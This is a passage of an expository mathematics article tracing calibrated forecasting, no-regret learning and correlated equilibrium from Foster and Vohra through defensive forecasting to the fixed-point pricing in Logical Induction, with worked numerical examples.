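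In 1985 Mark Schervish showed that uncountably many sequences defeat any given deterministic method, and Belot shows that such sequences are typical in the topological sense. After any finite run of weather, a long enough spell that contradicts the forecasts makes the average error exceed 1/4 on either the days with high forecasts or the days with low ones. A typical sequence contains infinitely many such spells. Yet Dawid's forecaster assigns probability zero to the set of all sequences that would defeat them.

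### Drawing the forecast at random

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomises can make the long-run calibration error as small as they like. This holds even if a rainmaker who knows the forecaster's method and all past forecasts chooses the weather, as long as the rainmaker chooses each day's weather without seeing that day's random draw. The paper had circulated as a report since 1991. According to Hart, the result was so surprising that several journals rejected the paper without review because it "cannot be true".

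The theorem requires that the rainmaker not see the randomly drawn forecast before choosing the weather. If the rainmaker makes it rain after seeing 49% and keeps the day dry after seeing 51%, both forecasts are badly wrong, however the forecaster chose between them. The theorem therefore does not answer Morgenstern's objection to public economic forecasts, because voters and suppliers react to the published number. It does cover opponents who react to earlier forecasts or who move at the same time as the forecaster.

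### Hart's proof

Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a proof he found in 1995 that treats forecasting over T days as a zero-sum game. The forecaster may announce only the midpoints of N equal parts of the interval from 0 to 1. Each day the rainmaker chooses the weather and the forecaster simultaneously chooses a forecast, and both remember all past choices. After T days, the forecaster loses, and the rainmaker gains, the total calibration error. The game is finite because each player has finitely many pure strategies, each of which fixes a choice for every possible history.

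Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's mixed strategy. Each day the forecaster can calculate the probability of rain given the history so far and announce the nearest permitted value. This method has two sources of error.

One is rounding. The forecast differs from the probability of rain by at most 1/(2N) each day, which adds up to at most T/(2N).

The other is chance. On n days with the same forecast, the number of rainy days differs from the sum of their probabilities. Each day's deviation averages zero given the past, so deviations on different days are uncorrelated and their variances add. Each variance is at most 1/4, so the expected size of the total deviation is at most ½√n. The sum of these bounds over the N forecast values is largest when the forecaster uses each value on T/N days, which gives N × ½√(T/N) = ½√(NT).

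The expected total error is therefore at most

T/(2N) + ½√(NT).

A finer grid reduces the rounding error but leaves fewer days for each value, so chance matters more. The two terms are equal when N is the cube root of T, and their sum is then T^(2/3). Over a million days, a grid of 100 values makes each term 5,000, so the error is at most 10,000 days, or 1% on average. With only 10 values the bound is about 5.2%, mostly because of rounding, and with 1,000 values it is about 1.6%, mostly because of chance. A million days is more than 2,700 years, but a forecaster who accepts an average error of 10% needs only 10 values and 1,000 days.

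So far we have assumed that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, and shown that for each such strategy some forecasting method keeps the error below T^(2/3). We need a single method that does so against every strategy. Its existence does not follow by logic alone. As Hart points out, every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of all children. The minimax theorem proves that such a method exists, because in a finite zero-sum game with mixed strategies the forecaster can do as well by choosing first as by choosing after learning the rainmaker's strategy. This argument fails without randomness. For each fixed sequence of weather, the deterministic method that announces that sequence has no error, but no deterministic method does well against every sequence.

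The theorem gives the forecaster a random choice among complete plans for all T days. Since both players remember everything, a theorem Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 lets the forecaster make a new random choice each day instead.

Hart's proof shows that a good method exists but gives no practical way to find it. With just ten days and two permitted forecasts, the rainmaker might have to respond to any of 349,525 histories, and so has 2³⁴⁹⁵²⁵ pure strategies. Other proofs give usable methods. In 1999 Foster published an efficient one whose error is also of order T^(2/3).

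### What a calibrated record proves

The forecaster in Foster and Vohra's theorem needs no knowledge of meteorology, only a record of past forecasts and weather, so a good calibration score is not evidence of expertise. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting", because the forecaster is repairing the old record instead of predicting the next day.

Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, recommend judging experts by the Brier score instead. This is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. It is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part is the average squared difference between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast. The refinement part is small if days with the same forecast mostly have the same weather.

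In the table above, the calibration part is 0.0325 and the refinement part is 0.245, which gives a Brier score of 0.2775. It rained on 9 of the 20 days, so a forecaster who always announced 45% would have done better, scoring 0.2475 with a calibration part of 0. Even with perfect calibration, the sorting of the days in the table would have lowered the score only from 0.2475 to 0.245.

Calibrated forecasts are still useful for making decisions. Suppose a traveller loses 1 by carrying an umbrella and 5 by getting wet, so the umbrella is worth carrying if the chance of rain is above 20%. If the forecasts are calibrated, it rains on 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%. On those days the traveller loses 1 by carrying the umbrella, and would lose 1.5 on average by leaving it at home. So the traveller can treat the forecast as a true probability, without knowing who made it or how. But a forecaster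 who always announces the long-run frequency of rain is also calibrated, and the traveller then does the same thing every day.

Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose old forecasting model was not calibrated. The team that placed the orders had learned to buy more than the forecasts suggested. When a more accurate and calibrated model replaced the old one, the retailer lost money until the team stopped adjusting the forecasts upward.

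### From calibrated forecasts to correlated equilibrium

In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, Foster and Vohra (1997) consider two players who repeatedly play the same game. Before each round, each player forecasts the probabilities of the other's actions and then plays a best reply to that forecast. If both players' forecasts are calibrated, the frequencies of the action pairs they play approach the set of correlated equilibria.

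If the first player always breaks ties in the same way, they chose the same best reply a in every round in which they made a particular forecast x. Because the forecasts are calibrated, the second player's actual frequencies in these rounds were close to x, so no other single action would have done noticeably better than a. The same is true for every other forecast that leads to a, so the first player could not have gained much by switching to any other action b whenever they chose a. The same argument applies to the second player, and this is the condition for a correlated equilibrium.

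In the crossing game, suppose the first driver forecasts that the second will wait on even days and go on odd days, and the second driver makes the opposite forecast about the first. Each driver goes when expecting the other to wait, so both forecasts are right every time. Over many days, their actions have the same frequencies as they would with the traffic light. Foster and Vohra also show that for every correlated equilibrium, some calibrated way of forecasting leads the players to it.

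Since the players move simultaneously, neither sees the other's forecast before acting, so calibration is possible. If the players have more than two actions, Hart's proof still works when the grid consists of probability distributions instead of numbers. It follows that every finite game has a correlated equilibrium. The proof uses the minimax theorem but no fixed point theorem.

### How small the error can be

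Hart's T^(2/3) is an upper bound on the best forecaster's total error. A rainmaker who decides each day's weather by tossing a fair coin gives a lower bound. The best forecaster then always announces 50%, and the expected total error is of order √T, or about 400 over a million days. For two decades nobody narrowed the gap between √T and T^(2/3).

Announcing the true probability of rain is not always the best way to keep calibration error low. *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (Qiao and Valiant, 2020) gives an example in which the weather is random for the first third of the time, then always rainy, then always dry. Suppose the forecaster announces 50% on 300 random days and 160 of them are rainy, 10 more than forecast. Once the dry spell begins, the forecaster knows it will not rain but can still announce 50% for 20 days, which brings the excess down to 0.

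The rainmaker can make such repairs harder. If it has rained too often on days with a forecast of 50%, the rainmaker raises the probability of rain above 50%, so further forecasts of 50% tend to widen the gap. But preserving every past error in this way limits the probability to a range that halves with each move. After about 20 moves over a million days, the probabilities left in that range are nearly equal, and the rainmaker has to give up some errors to preserve others.

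Qiao and Valiant turned this trade-off into the *sign-preservation game*, played on a row of empty cells that each stand for a small range of rain probabilities. In each round, player A, the rainmaker, picks an empty cell, and player F, the forecaster, writes a plus or a minus in it. A plus means it has rained more often than forecast, and a minus means less often. Each new sign cancels every plus to its right and every minus to its left, because a lower probability of rain lets the forecaster offset an excess of rainy days, and a higher one lets them offset a shortage. Player A wants as many signs as possible to survive. With three cells, A can preserve two signs by picking the middle cell first, then the right cell if F wrote a plus or the left cell if F wrote a minus. In the same way, A can preserve all the signs for eight rounds on 255 cells. By nesting copies of the 255-cell game inside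 each other, Qiao and Valiant proved that the rainmaker can force a total error of order T^0.528.

In *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) changed the game so that A can reuse a cell whose sign has gone. They showed that a good strategy for F in this game gives a good forecasting method. As in Hart's proof, the forecaster can start by assuming they know the probability of rain. If the gap at an old value is likely to shrink that day, they announce that value. Otherwise they announce a value slightly above or below the true probability, as F's strategy dictates, so that later errors are more likely to cancel the new one. This uses fewer different forecast values than rounding, so chance adds less to the error.

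F's strategy splits the row in half, then splits each half the same way, down to single cells. A sign in the right half removes all the minuses in the left half. If it removes many, F can write more minuses from then on, and so leaves fewer pluses. Dagan and colleagues proved that after n rounds on n cells, at most about n^(1−ε) signs survive, for some ε above 0. The corresponding forecaster has total error of order T^(2/3−ε/18), the first improvement on T^(2/3), but the proof does not give a value for ε.

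They also raised the lower bound for randomised forecasters to T^0.54389. This bound holds even if the rainmaker ignores the forecasts and draws the whole sequence of weather at random in advance.

Dagan and colleagues relied on the minimax theorem, so they had no efficient algorithm. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, July 2026) supplied one. The algorithm replaces the unknown probability of rain with an estimate and adds a correction that keeps the differences between the estimates and the actual weather from building up. It takes about T^(7/2) steps, which is 10²¹ for a million days, so it is efficient only in the theoretical sense.

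In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson's *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.662942288. It combines a simpler strategy for F, which leaves at most about n^0.966 signs after n rounds on n cells, with a more efficient way to turn that strategy into forecasts. If we ignore constant factors, this lowers the upper bound for a million days from 10,000 to about 9,500, while the lower bound is about 1,800. A better strategy for F would reduce the exponent further, but the paper's formula for converting signs into forecasting errors always gives an exponent above 0.6. If the true exponent is closer to the lower bound's 0.544, proving it will take a different conversion.

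## 1997 to 2008: the fixed point inside learning without regret

Calibrated forecasts can lead players to a correlated equilibrium, but players can also reach one without forecasting each other's actions. They do so if no player would have done much better by applying a simple rule to change their past choices. Most algorithms that guarantee this compute a fixed point in every round.

### External regret and swap regret

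A street vendor sells one product a day. The table shows what each product would have earned per day over 12 days, given the weather and what rival vendors were selling.

| Days | Product sold | Ice cream | Coffee | Umbrellas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Ice cream | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| 5–8 | Coffee | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 9–12 | Umbrellas | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The vendor earned 400 in total. *External regret* is how much more the learner would have earned by always taking the best single action. Selling coffee every day would also have earned 400, and the other two products would have earned less, so the vendor's external regret is 0.

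But if the vendor had sold coffee on each of the ice cream days, the total would have been 440. *Swap regret* is how much more the learner would have gained under the best rule φ that replaces each action a with φ(a) whenever the learner chose a. *Internal regret* allows only rules that change a single action. Both are 40 here. With N actions, swap regret is at most N times internal regret, because any rule φ combines at most N such changes.

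The example needs three products. With only two, switching to the second on every day the vendor sold the first would mean always selling the second, so a vendor with no external regret would also have no swap regret.

A *no-regret learner* is an algorithm whose average regret per round tends to zero, whatever the payoffs are. James Hannan found one for external regret in 1957. A common method today gives each action a weight, multiplies the weight after each round by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's payoff, and plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. With N actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the external regret of this method after T rounds is at most of order √(T log N).

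### Why low swap regret leads to correlated equilibrium

Suppose some players have repeated a game T times. A mediator picks one of the rounds at random and privately tells each player which action they played in it. If a player follows a rule φ instead of the recommendation, their average gain is what φ would have gained over the history, divided by T. So if no player's swap regret exceeds R, nobody can gain more than R/T on average by departing from the recommendations. Blum and Mansour's theorem in *From External to Internal Regret* is that the record of play is therefore an approximate correlated equilibrium with error R/T.

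The vendor's record fails this test. A vendor told to sell ice cream knows that the mediator picked one of the first four days, when coffee earned 10 more. The mediator picks one of those days a third of the time, so switching to coffee gains 3.3 on average, which is the swap regret of 40 divided by 12.

The players can choose independently in every round and still produce a correlated record, because the mediator uses the same round for all of them. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), also prove the converse, that the frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria only if every player's average internal regret tends to zero. The frequencies need not converge to a single equilibrium.

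Low external regret gives a weaker result, a *coarse* correlated equilibrium, in which players have to decide whether to follow the recommendation before they hear it. In a two-player zero-sum game this is enough to find optimal strategies. If each player's external regret over T rounds is at most R, neither player could gain more than 2R/T by deviating from the players' average strategies. Letting T grow gives another proof of the minimax theorem that uses no fixed point.

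### One learner for each action

Blum and Mansour showed how to build a learner with low swap regret from any learner with low external regret.

1. Assign a separate no-external-regret learner to each of the N actions. Learner i has to find the best replacement for action i.
2. In each round, learner i recommends a mixed strategy, which becomes row i of a matrix Q. No entry is negative and each row adds up to 1, so Q is *row-stochastic*.
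3. Find a mixed strategy p with pQ = p, and play it.
4. Once the payoffs are known, multiply them by pᵢ and report the result to learner i as its payoffs for the round.

Suppose there are two actions. Learner 1 recommends them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and learner 2 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, so

Q = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.3, 0.7]].

The strategy p = (0.75, 0.25) satisfies pQ = p, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. Drawing an action directly from p is therefore equivalent to drawing a learner from p and following its advice.

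If the payoffs of the two actions are 1 and 0.2, the player earns 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8 on average. Learner 1's advice is worth 0.92, or 0.69 after scaling by 0.75. Learner 2's advice is worth 0.44, or 0.11 after scaling by 0.25. The learners' scaled payoffs therefore also add up to 0.8. If the player had chosen p = (0.5, 0.5), which is not a fixed point, the learners would have earned a total of 0.68 and the player only 0.6. The learners' guarantees would then apply to a total higher than the player's payoff.

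For any rule φ, learner i earns at least what it would have earned by always recommending φ(i), minus its external regret. Because of the fixed point, the learners' earnings add up to what the player earned. The earnings they are compared with add up to what the player would have earned by following φ. So the player's swap regret is at most the sum of the learners' external regrets.

Each learner handles only a share of the play, and the shares add up to 1 in every round, so the total swap regret is at most of order √(TN log N), compared with √(T log N) for external regret. With 100 actions, and ignoring constant factors, these bounds guarantee an average regret of 0.1 per round after about 46,000 rounds for swap regret and 460 for external regret. Blum and Mansour also proved that an opponent who reacts to the learner's choices can force a swap regret of order √(TN).

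In practice, the vendor might never find out what the other products would have earned. Blum and Mansour adapted the method to learners who see only the payoff of the action they played, but their bound was larger, of order N√(NT log N). Gilles Stoltz soon reduced it to N√(T log N).

### A fixed point that is easy to find

Multiplying a mixed strategy p by a row-stochastic matrix Q gives another mixed strategy. The map from p to pQ is a continuous function from a simplex to itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, which says that a matrix without negative entries has an eigenvector without negative entries, also implies this.

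Elementary algebra is also enough. Each row of Q adds up to 1, so each row of Q minus the identity matrix adds up to 0. That matrix is therefore singular, so some nonzero list of numbers v satisfies vQ = v. Replacing every entry of v by its absolute value gives a list w. Since Q has no negative entries, each entry of wQ is at least as large as the corresponding entry of w. But multiplying by Q preserves the total, so wQ = w. Dividing w by its total gives p.

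With N actions, we find p by solving N linear equations. In the example, p₁ = 0.9p₁ + 0.3p₂ gives p₁ = 3p₂, and since p₁ + p₂ = 1, p = (0.75, 0.25). Solving the equations takes on the order of N³ steps, or about a million for 100 actions. By contrast, the function Nash used in 1951 multiplies the players' probabilities together, and finding its fixed points is PPAD-hard.

Applying Q repeatedly also works in this example. From (0.5, 0.5), the probability of the first action rises to 0.6, 0.66, 0.696 and on towards 0.75. This can fail for other matrices. If each learner recommends the other's action, the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) alternate forever, although the equations still have the solution (0.5, 0.5).

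### Balancing the regrets

Hart and Mas-Colell had used a fixed point of this kind before Blum and Mansour, but they built the matrix directly from the player's regrets. Let R(j, k) be what the player would have gained by playing k whenever they played j, or 0 if that is negative. In each round, the player chooses action j with probability q(j), where for every j

sum over k of q(k)R(k, j) = q(j) × (sum over k of R(j, k)).

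If we think of probability as flowing from j to k at the rate R(j, k), this equation means that as much flows into each action as flows out. In the vendor's record, the only positive regret is for not replacing ice cream with coffee. Probability flows from ice cream to coffee and none flows back, so the flows balance only if ice cream has probability 0. The vendor stops selling ice cream for now and can divide the days between coffee and umbrellas in any way.

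Given the next payoffs u, the gain from replacing j with k changes on average by q(j)(u(k) − u(j)). If we multiply each change by the current regret R(j, k) and add the results, each payoff u(j) is multiplied by the flow into j minus the flow out of j, which is 0. The expected change is therefore at right angles to the list of current regrets, whatever the payoffs are. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of the list grows by at most a constant per round on average. The length therefore grows no faster than √T, and the average regret falls at least as fast as 1/√T. Hart and Mas-Colell obtain this from a more general theorem that David Blackwell published in 1956.

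Their best-known procedure does not use the fixed point. The player either repeats the previous round's action j or switches to another action k, with the probability of each switch proportional to R(j, k). If all the players do this, the frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria with probability 1. But an opponent who knows that a player uses this procedure can keep that player's regret from vanishing, whereas the version with the fixed point makes regret vanish against any opponent.

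### Learning over rules

Stoltz and Lugosi's *Internal Regret in On-Line Portfolio Selection* (2003) gave another way to control internal regret. It replaced the N learners with one, which puts weights on the N(N − 1) rules of the form "replace i with j". The player then finds a mixed strategy that the weighted average of the rules leaves unchanged. Blum and Mansour point out that controlling swap regret directly in this way would require the learner to handle all Nᴺ rules, which is ten billion for ten actions.

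Gordon, Greenwald and Marks (2008), in *No-Regret Learning in Convex Games*, developed this idea into a general method. Let the player choose points from any compact convex set C, and let Φ be a convex set of functions from C to itself. *Φ-regret* is what the player would have gained by replacing every choice x with φ(x), for the best φ in Φ. If Φ contains only constant functions, this is external regret, and if it contains all functions, it is swap regret. Each round has three steps:

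1. A no-external-regret learner whose "actions" are the functions in Φ proposes one of them, φₜ.
2. The player finds a point xₜ with φₜ(xₜ) = xₜ and plays it.
3. When the payoff function uₜ is known, the player tells the learner that each φ in Φ would have earned uₜ(φ(xₜ)).

The Φ-regret of the player is

max over φ of the sum of uₜ(φ(xₜ)) − the sum of uₜ(xₜ).

Since xₜ = φₜ(xₜ), the last sum equals the sum of uₜ(φₜ(xₜ)), which is the learner's total payoff. So the player's Φ-regret equals the learner's external regret over Φ.

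An approximate fixed point is also enough. If φₜ moves xₜ by at most 1/√t, and moving a point by a distance d changes the payoff by at most d, the errors over T rounds add up to at most 2√T. For a million rounds, this bound is 2,000, or 0.002 per round. An earlier version of the method, from 2007, needed exact fixed points.

If C is the set of mixed strategies over N actions and Φ is the set of linear maps, then each φ is a row-stochastic matrix. A matrix's payoff is the sum of separate payoffs for its rows, so each row can be learned separately. This is essentially Blum and Mansour's method.

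For other sets C, the linear maps are harder to describe, but their fixed points are still easy to find. In sequential games such as poker, the number of pure strategies can be exponential in the size of the game tree, so using one learner per pure strategy is impractical. Farina and Pipis (2023), in *Polynomial-Time Linear-Swap Regret Minimization in Imperfect-Information Sequential Games*, represent a mixed strategy by one number for each sequence of a player's own actions. They show that a manageable number of linear constraints describes all the linear maps from the set of these strategies to itself. Linear programming then finds the fixed points.

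Gordon and colleagues also allowed some maps that are not linear. They divide a set with flat sides into simplices whose corners are corners of the set. As in Kakutani's proof, they choose an image for each corner and extend the map linearly within each simplex. The player can then find a fixed point by checking the simplices one at a time, which is practical only if there aren't too many.

### When the fixed point is hard to find

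Let Φ be a finite set of continuous functions from a compact convex set to itself. In 2007 Hazan and Kale proved in *Computational Equivalence of Fixed Points and No Regret Algorithms* that, under certain assumptions, an efficient algorithm with low Φ-regret exists if and only if there is an efficient way to find an ε-fixed point of every weighted average of functions in Φ.

One direction is the method of the previous section. For the other, suppose we have a Φ-regret algorithm and want to find an ε-fixed point of some φ in Φ. We run the algorithm, choosing the payoffs ourselves, and check how far φ moves each point xₜ that it plays. If the distance is at most ε, xₜ is an ε-fixed point and we stop. Otherwise we announce a linear payoff function that is 0 at xₜ and rises by 1 per unit of distance in the direction of φ(xₜ). The algorithm earns 0 in that round, and would have earned more than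 ε by playing φ(xₜ).

If the algorithm went T rounds without playing an ε-fixed point of φ, its Φ-regret would exceed εT. Suppose its regret is at most √T. With ε = 0.01, the two bounds contradict each other once T reaches 10,000, so the algorithm must play a 0.01-fixed point of φ within 10,000 rounds.

The proof assumes that the algorithm keeps its regret low against every sequence of payoffs, including payoffs chosen after xₜ is known. It therefore does not show that learning is hard in any particular game, where the payoffs may be much less adversarial. The proof also assumes that the algorithm plays a single point of the set in each round and that the rules in Φ act on that point.

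Since finding approximate Brouwer fixed points is PPAD-hard, the theorem seemed to rule out efficient learning against most nonlinear rules. Hazan and Kale give Nash's function as an example. If Φ contains it, an efficient algorithm with low Φ-regret would find approximate Nash equilibria. Ordinary swap regret avoids this difficulty because its rules, which replace actions with other actions, are linear in the action probabilities.

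Much simpler nonlinear rules cause the same difficulty. Suppose a player has many separate yes-or-no decisions, and a point lists the probability of "yes" for each. The rule "say yes to the third question if you were going to say yes to the first two" replaces the third probability with the product of the first two. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games*, proved that keeping regret low against rules with products of just two probabilities is PPAD-hard for an algorithm that must play a single point. They also found that the difficulty disappears if the algorithm may play a probability distribution over points, because it then needs only a distribution whose average stays the same when the rule is applied to each point.

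## 2005 to 2016: forecasts and prices that no continuous bettor can beat

No forecaster who commits to a single number each day can be calibrated against every sequence of weather. Foster and Vohra avoided this problem by drawing the forecasts at random. The other way is to relax the test so that a small change in the forecast changes the result only slightly. A forecaster can then pass without randomness, and in the simplest case the proof needs only the intermediate value theorem. In 2016 the same idea was combined with Brouwer's theorem to assign prices to mathematical statements that nobody had yet proved or refuted.

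### Betting against a forecaster

In *Defensive Forecasting* (2005), Vovk, Takemura and Shafer test forecasts by letting someone bet against them. Each day the forecaster announces a probability p of rain, and a player called Skeptic buys s tickets at price p, or sells them if s is negative. Each ticket pays y, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, so Skeptic's capital changes by s(y − p).

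Suppose Skeptic starts with 1 and never risks going into debt. If the forecasts are the true probabilities, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so reaching 20 is good evidence against the forecasts. Jean Ville, whose proof of the minimax theorem inspired von Neumann and Morgenstern's, showed that betting is as powerful as any other statistical test. If the forecaster's model gives an event a probability below 1/20, some betting strategy raises the capital above 20 whenever the event happens.

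Now suppose that Skeptic has to announce a continuous function S before the forecaster chooses p, and then buys S(p) tickets. The capital changes by S(p)(y − p), and the forecaster can stop it from ever growing:

- If S(p) = 0 for some p, the forecaster announces that p. Skeptic buys nothing, and the capital stays the same.
- If S is positive everywhere, the forecaster announces 1. Skeptic pays 1 for tickets that never pay more than 1.
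- If S is negative everywhere, the forecaster announces 0. Skeptic sells tickets for nothing.

By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that is never zero has the same sign everywhere, so there are no other cases. The argument works for both values of y, so, unlike Foster and Vohra's theorem, it holds even if a rainmaker sees the forecast before choosing the weather.

The chosen forecast p is a fixed point of the map that adds S(p) to p, then replaces results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1. It also satisfies the *variational inequality* S(p)(x − p) ≤ 0 for every x between 0 and 1.

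Suppose S(p) = 2 − 5p. At a forecast of 0.3, Skeptic would buy half a ticket, gaining 0.35 if it rains and losing 0.15 if it doesn't. At 0.4 Skeptic buys nothing, so the forecaster announces 0.4. If S(p) = 2 − p, Skeptic buys at any price, so the forecaster announces 1. Skeptic then pays 1 for one ticket, gets the money back if it rains and loses it if it doesn't.

If S can jump, the proof fails. Suppose Skeptic buys one ticket if p is below 1/2 and sells one otherwise, so that S goes from 1 to −1 without being 0. If the forecaster announces 0.49, the rainmaker makes it rain and Skeptic gains 0.51. If the forecaster announces 0.5, the rainmaker keeps the day dry and Skeptic gains 0.5. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are worse for the forecaster, because each lets Skeptic gain 1. So whatever the forecasts, the rainmaker can make Skeptic gain at least 0.5 every day.

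### A bettor who remembers old errors

To get calibrated forecasts from this theorem, we need a Skeptic who would profit from poor calibration. Vovk and colleagues combine many bettors, each of whom watches a narrow range of forecasts and bets that past errors in that range will continue. After some simplification, the combined bet is

S(p) = sum over past days i of w(p, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ),

where the weight w(p, pᵢ) is larger the closer the old forecast pᵢ is to p.

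For example, suppose the forecaster announced 0.2 on a day when it rained and 0.7 on a day when it didn't. The errors are 0.8 and −0.7. If the weight is 1 minus the distance between the forecasts, then

S(p) = 0.8(1 − |p − 0.2|) − 0.7(1 − |p − 0.7|).

The only root is 0.5, where the weights are 0.7 and 0.8 and both terms are 0.56, so the weighted past errors cancel. The forecaster therefore announces 0.5.

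Since S(p)(y − p) is never positive, a new error never reinforces the accumulated ones. So, as in Hart and Mas-Colell's method, the accumulated error grows no faster than √T over T days. With a suitable formula for the weights, this bound holds simultaneously for all tests that pool nearby forecasts with weights that change no faster than the forecasts.

These forecasts approach 1/2 against the rainmaker who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. Pooling hides the errors, as it does for the forecaster in Dawid's example. Vovk and colleagues point out that an observer who measures the forecasts with finite precision cannot detect the errors either.

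They also ran a simulation with bell-shaped weights, finding the root each day by halving an interval ten times. Over 1,000 days with a 50% chance of rain, the forecasts were almost the same as those of a forecaster who announced the frequency of rain so far. The next 1,000 days were all dry, and the forecasts fell fairly quickly. The 1,000 days after that were all rainy, and the forecasts rose again but lingered around 1/2 on the way up.

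### Continuity or randomness

Vovk (2006), in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, calls continuity and randomness two "very natural" cheats that get round the impossibility of calibration. He chooses continuity and appeals to what he calls Brouwer's principle, that computable functions are continuous. If a program receives the forecast p only as a series of better and better approximations, and p is exactly 1/2, no finite number of them can rule out that p is slightly below 1/2. The program therefore cannot compute a bet that jumps at 1/2.

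Vovk traces the continuity idea to Leonid Levin's work in 1976. *Predictions as statements and decisions* reports that Takemura found the version for games in 2004. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the theorem to forecasts with many components, where fixed point theorems can replace the intermediate value theorem.

One cheat can be turned into the other. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, shows that randomised forecasts follow from the continuous theorem if we first smear out Skeptic's jumps. In the example above, we can replace the jump by a straight line from 1 at 0.49 to −1 at 0.5. The smeared function has its root at 0.495, halfway between the two, so the forecaster announces 0.49 or 0.5 with equal probability. Skeptic, who still bets with the jump, gains on average

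½(y − 0.49) − ½(y − 0.5) = 0.005,

whatever the weather, as long as the rainmaker doesn't see the draw. Vovk also shows that the forecaster never needs more possible forecasts than there are outcomes, which here means two.

### A defence of the method

Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, argue that the method is underappreciated. It treats forecasting as a way of correcting past errors and assumes nothing about the future. Most of their applications use one short routine, which announces 1 if S(1) ≥ 0, announces 0 if S(0) ≤ 0, and otherwise finds a root of S by bisection. An approximate root is enough, because if S(p) is within ε of 0, Skeptic gains at most ε that day. The forecaster only has to make ε shrink fast enough from day to day.

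Perdomo and Recht use the routine to combine the forecasts of N experts. Each day's loss is −log of the probability assigned to what happened. The forecaster's total loss exceeds that of the best expert by at most log N (about 6.9 for 1,000 experts), however many days there are. This guarantee is of little use if all the experts forecast badly.

A weak test also gives a weak guarantee. A forecaster who only has to match the total number of rainy days can forecast 0 on the first day and the previous day's weather (1 for rain, 0 for dry) from then on. The total of the forecasts then never differs from the number of rainy days by more than 1. Similarly, a forecaster might have to name a temperature each day so that the actual temperature stays below it on 90% of days. They can pass this test while ignoring the weather, by naming an impossibly high temperature on nine days out of ten and an impossibly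 low one on the tenth.

The results of stricter tests of such temperature forecasts jump when the forecast crosses the actual temperature, so Perdomo and Recht's forecaster chooses at random between two nearby values. They assume that the temperature has a random component that spreads it smoothly. The gap between the two values shrinks at least as fast as 1/t² on day t, so the errors it causes add up to a finite total over all time.

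The defence is therefore limited. Once somebody has chosen a test, the method passes it, but Perdomo and Recht stress that no algorithm can guarantee that the future will resemble the past. They argue that forecasters should state this assumption separately instead of reading it into a mathematical guarantee.

### Prices for unproved statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises the probabilities as proofs come in. Each probability is the price of a share that pays 1 if the statement is true. The algorithm must set these prices so that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

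For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 0.5 forever, a trader could buy one share a day. Once a proof appeared, every share would be worth 1, and the trader would gain 0.5 a day from then on.

Today's prices are hard to set because they have to take into account a trader's orders, which depend on those prices. Suppose a statement is true exactly if its own price today is below 0.5. A trader who buys at any price below 0.5 and sells at any other price profits whatever the price is. This trader's orders jump at 0.5, like the discontinuous Skeptic's bets. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require the number of shares a trader orders to be a continuous function of the prices.

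Suppose the trader's strategy for the day involves k statements. Their prices form a point V in the k-dimensional cube. Let T(V) be the list of shares that the trader would buy at these prices, with negative numbers for sales. Consider the map that changes the price of each statement φ from V(φ) to

max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(V)(φ))).

Adding shares to prices mixes units, but the map only needs to raise the price of what the trader buys and lower the price of what the trader sells. The map is continuous from the cube to itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point. If the trader buys shares of φ at the fixed point, their price must be 1, because otherwise the map would raise it. If the trader sells shares of φ, their price must be 0, because otherwise the map would lower it. Every purchase therefore costs as much as the share could ever pay, and every sale brings in nothing, so the trader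 cannot profit, whichever statements turn out to be true.

Suppose a trader deals in a statement and its negation, at prices a and b. Exactly one of them is true, so one share of each pays 1 in total. The trader buys 1 − a − b shares of each, or sells if this is negative. At prices 0.3 and 0.4, the trader buys 0.3 shares of each for 0.21 and is sure to receive 0.3. Adding the trade to the prices maps (a, b) to (1 − b, 1 − a), whose fixed points are exactly the pairs that add up to 1. The trader therefore forces the prices to add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation must. Applying the map repeatedly doesn't find the fixed points, because (0.3, 0.4) goes to (0.6, 0.7) and back again.

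### Finding the prices

On day n the algorithm tries every list of rational prices in turn until it finds one at which the trader's profit is at most 2⁻ⁿ, whichever statements turn out to be true. It can check each list because k statements have at most 2ᵏ combinations of truth values. The search must succeed, because the profit varies continuously with the prices and some rational prices are arbitrarily close to the fixed point. The algorithm checks only the profit, so the prices it accepts need not be near any exact fixed point.

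The trader's total profit is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, so it never exceeds 1. A fixed tolerance of 0.01 a day would allow a profit of 10,000 after a million days. A tolerance of 1/n on day n would allow a profit of only about 14 after a million days, but that limit would keep growing without bound.

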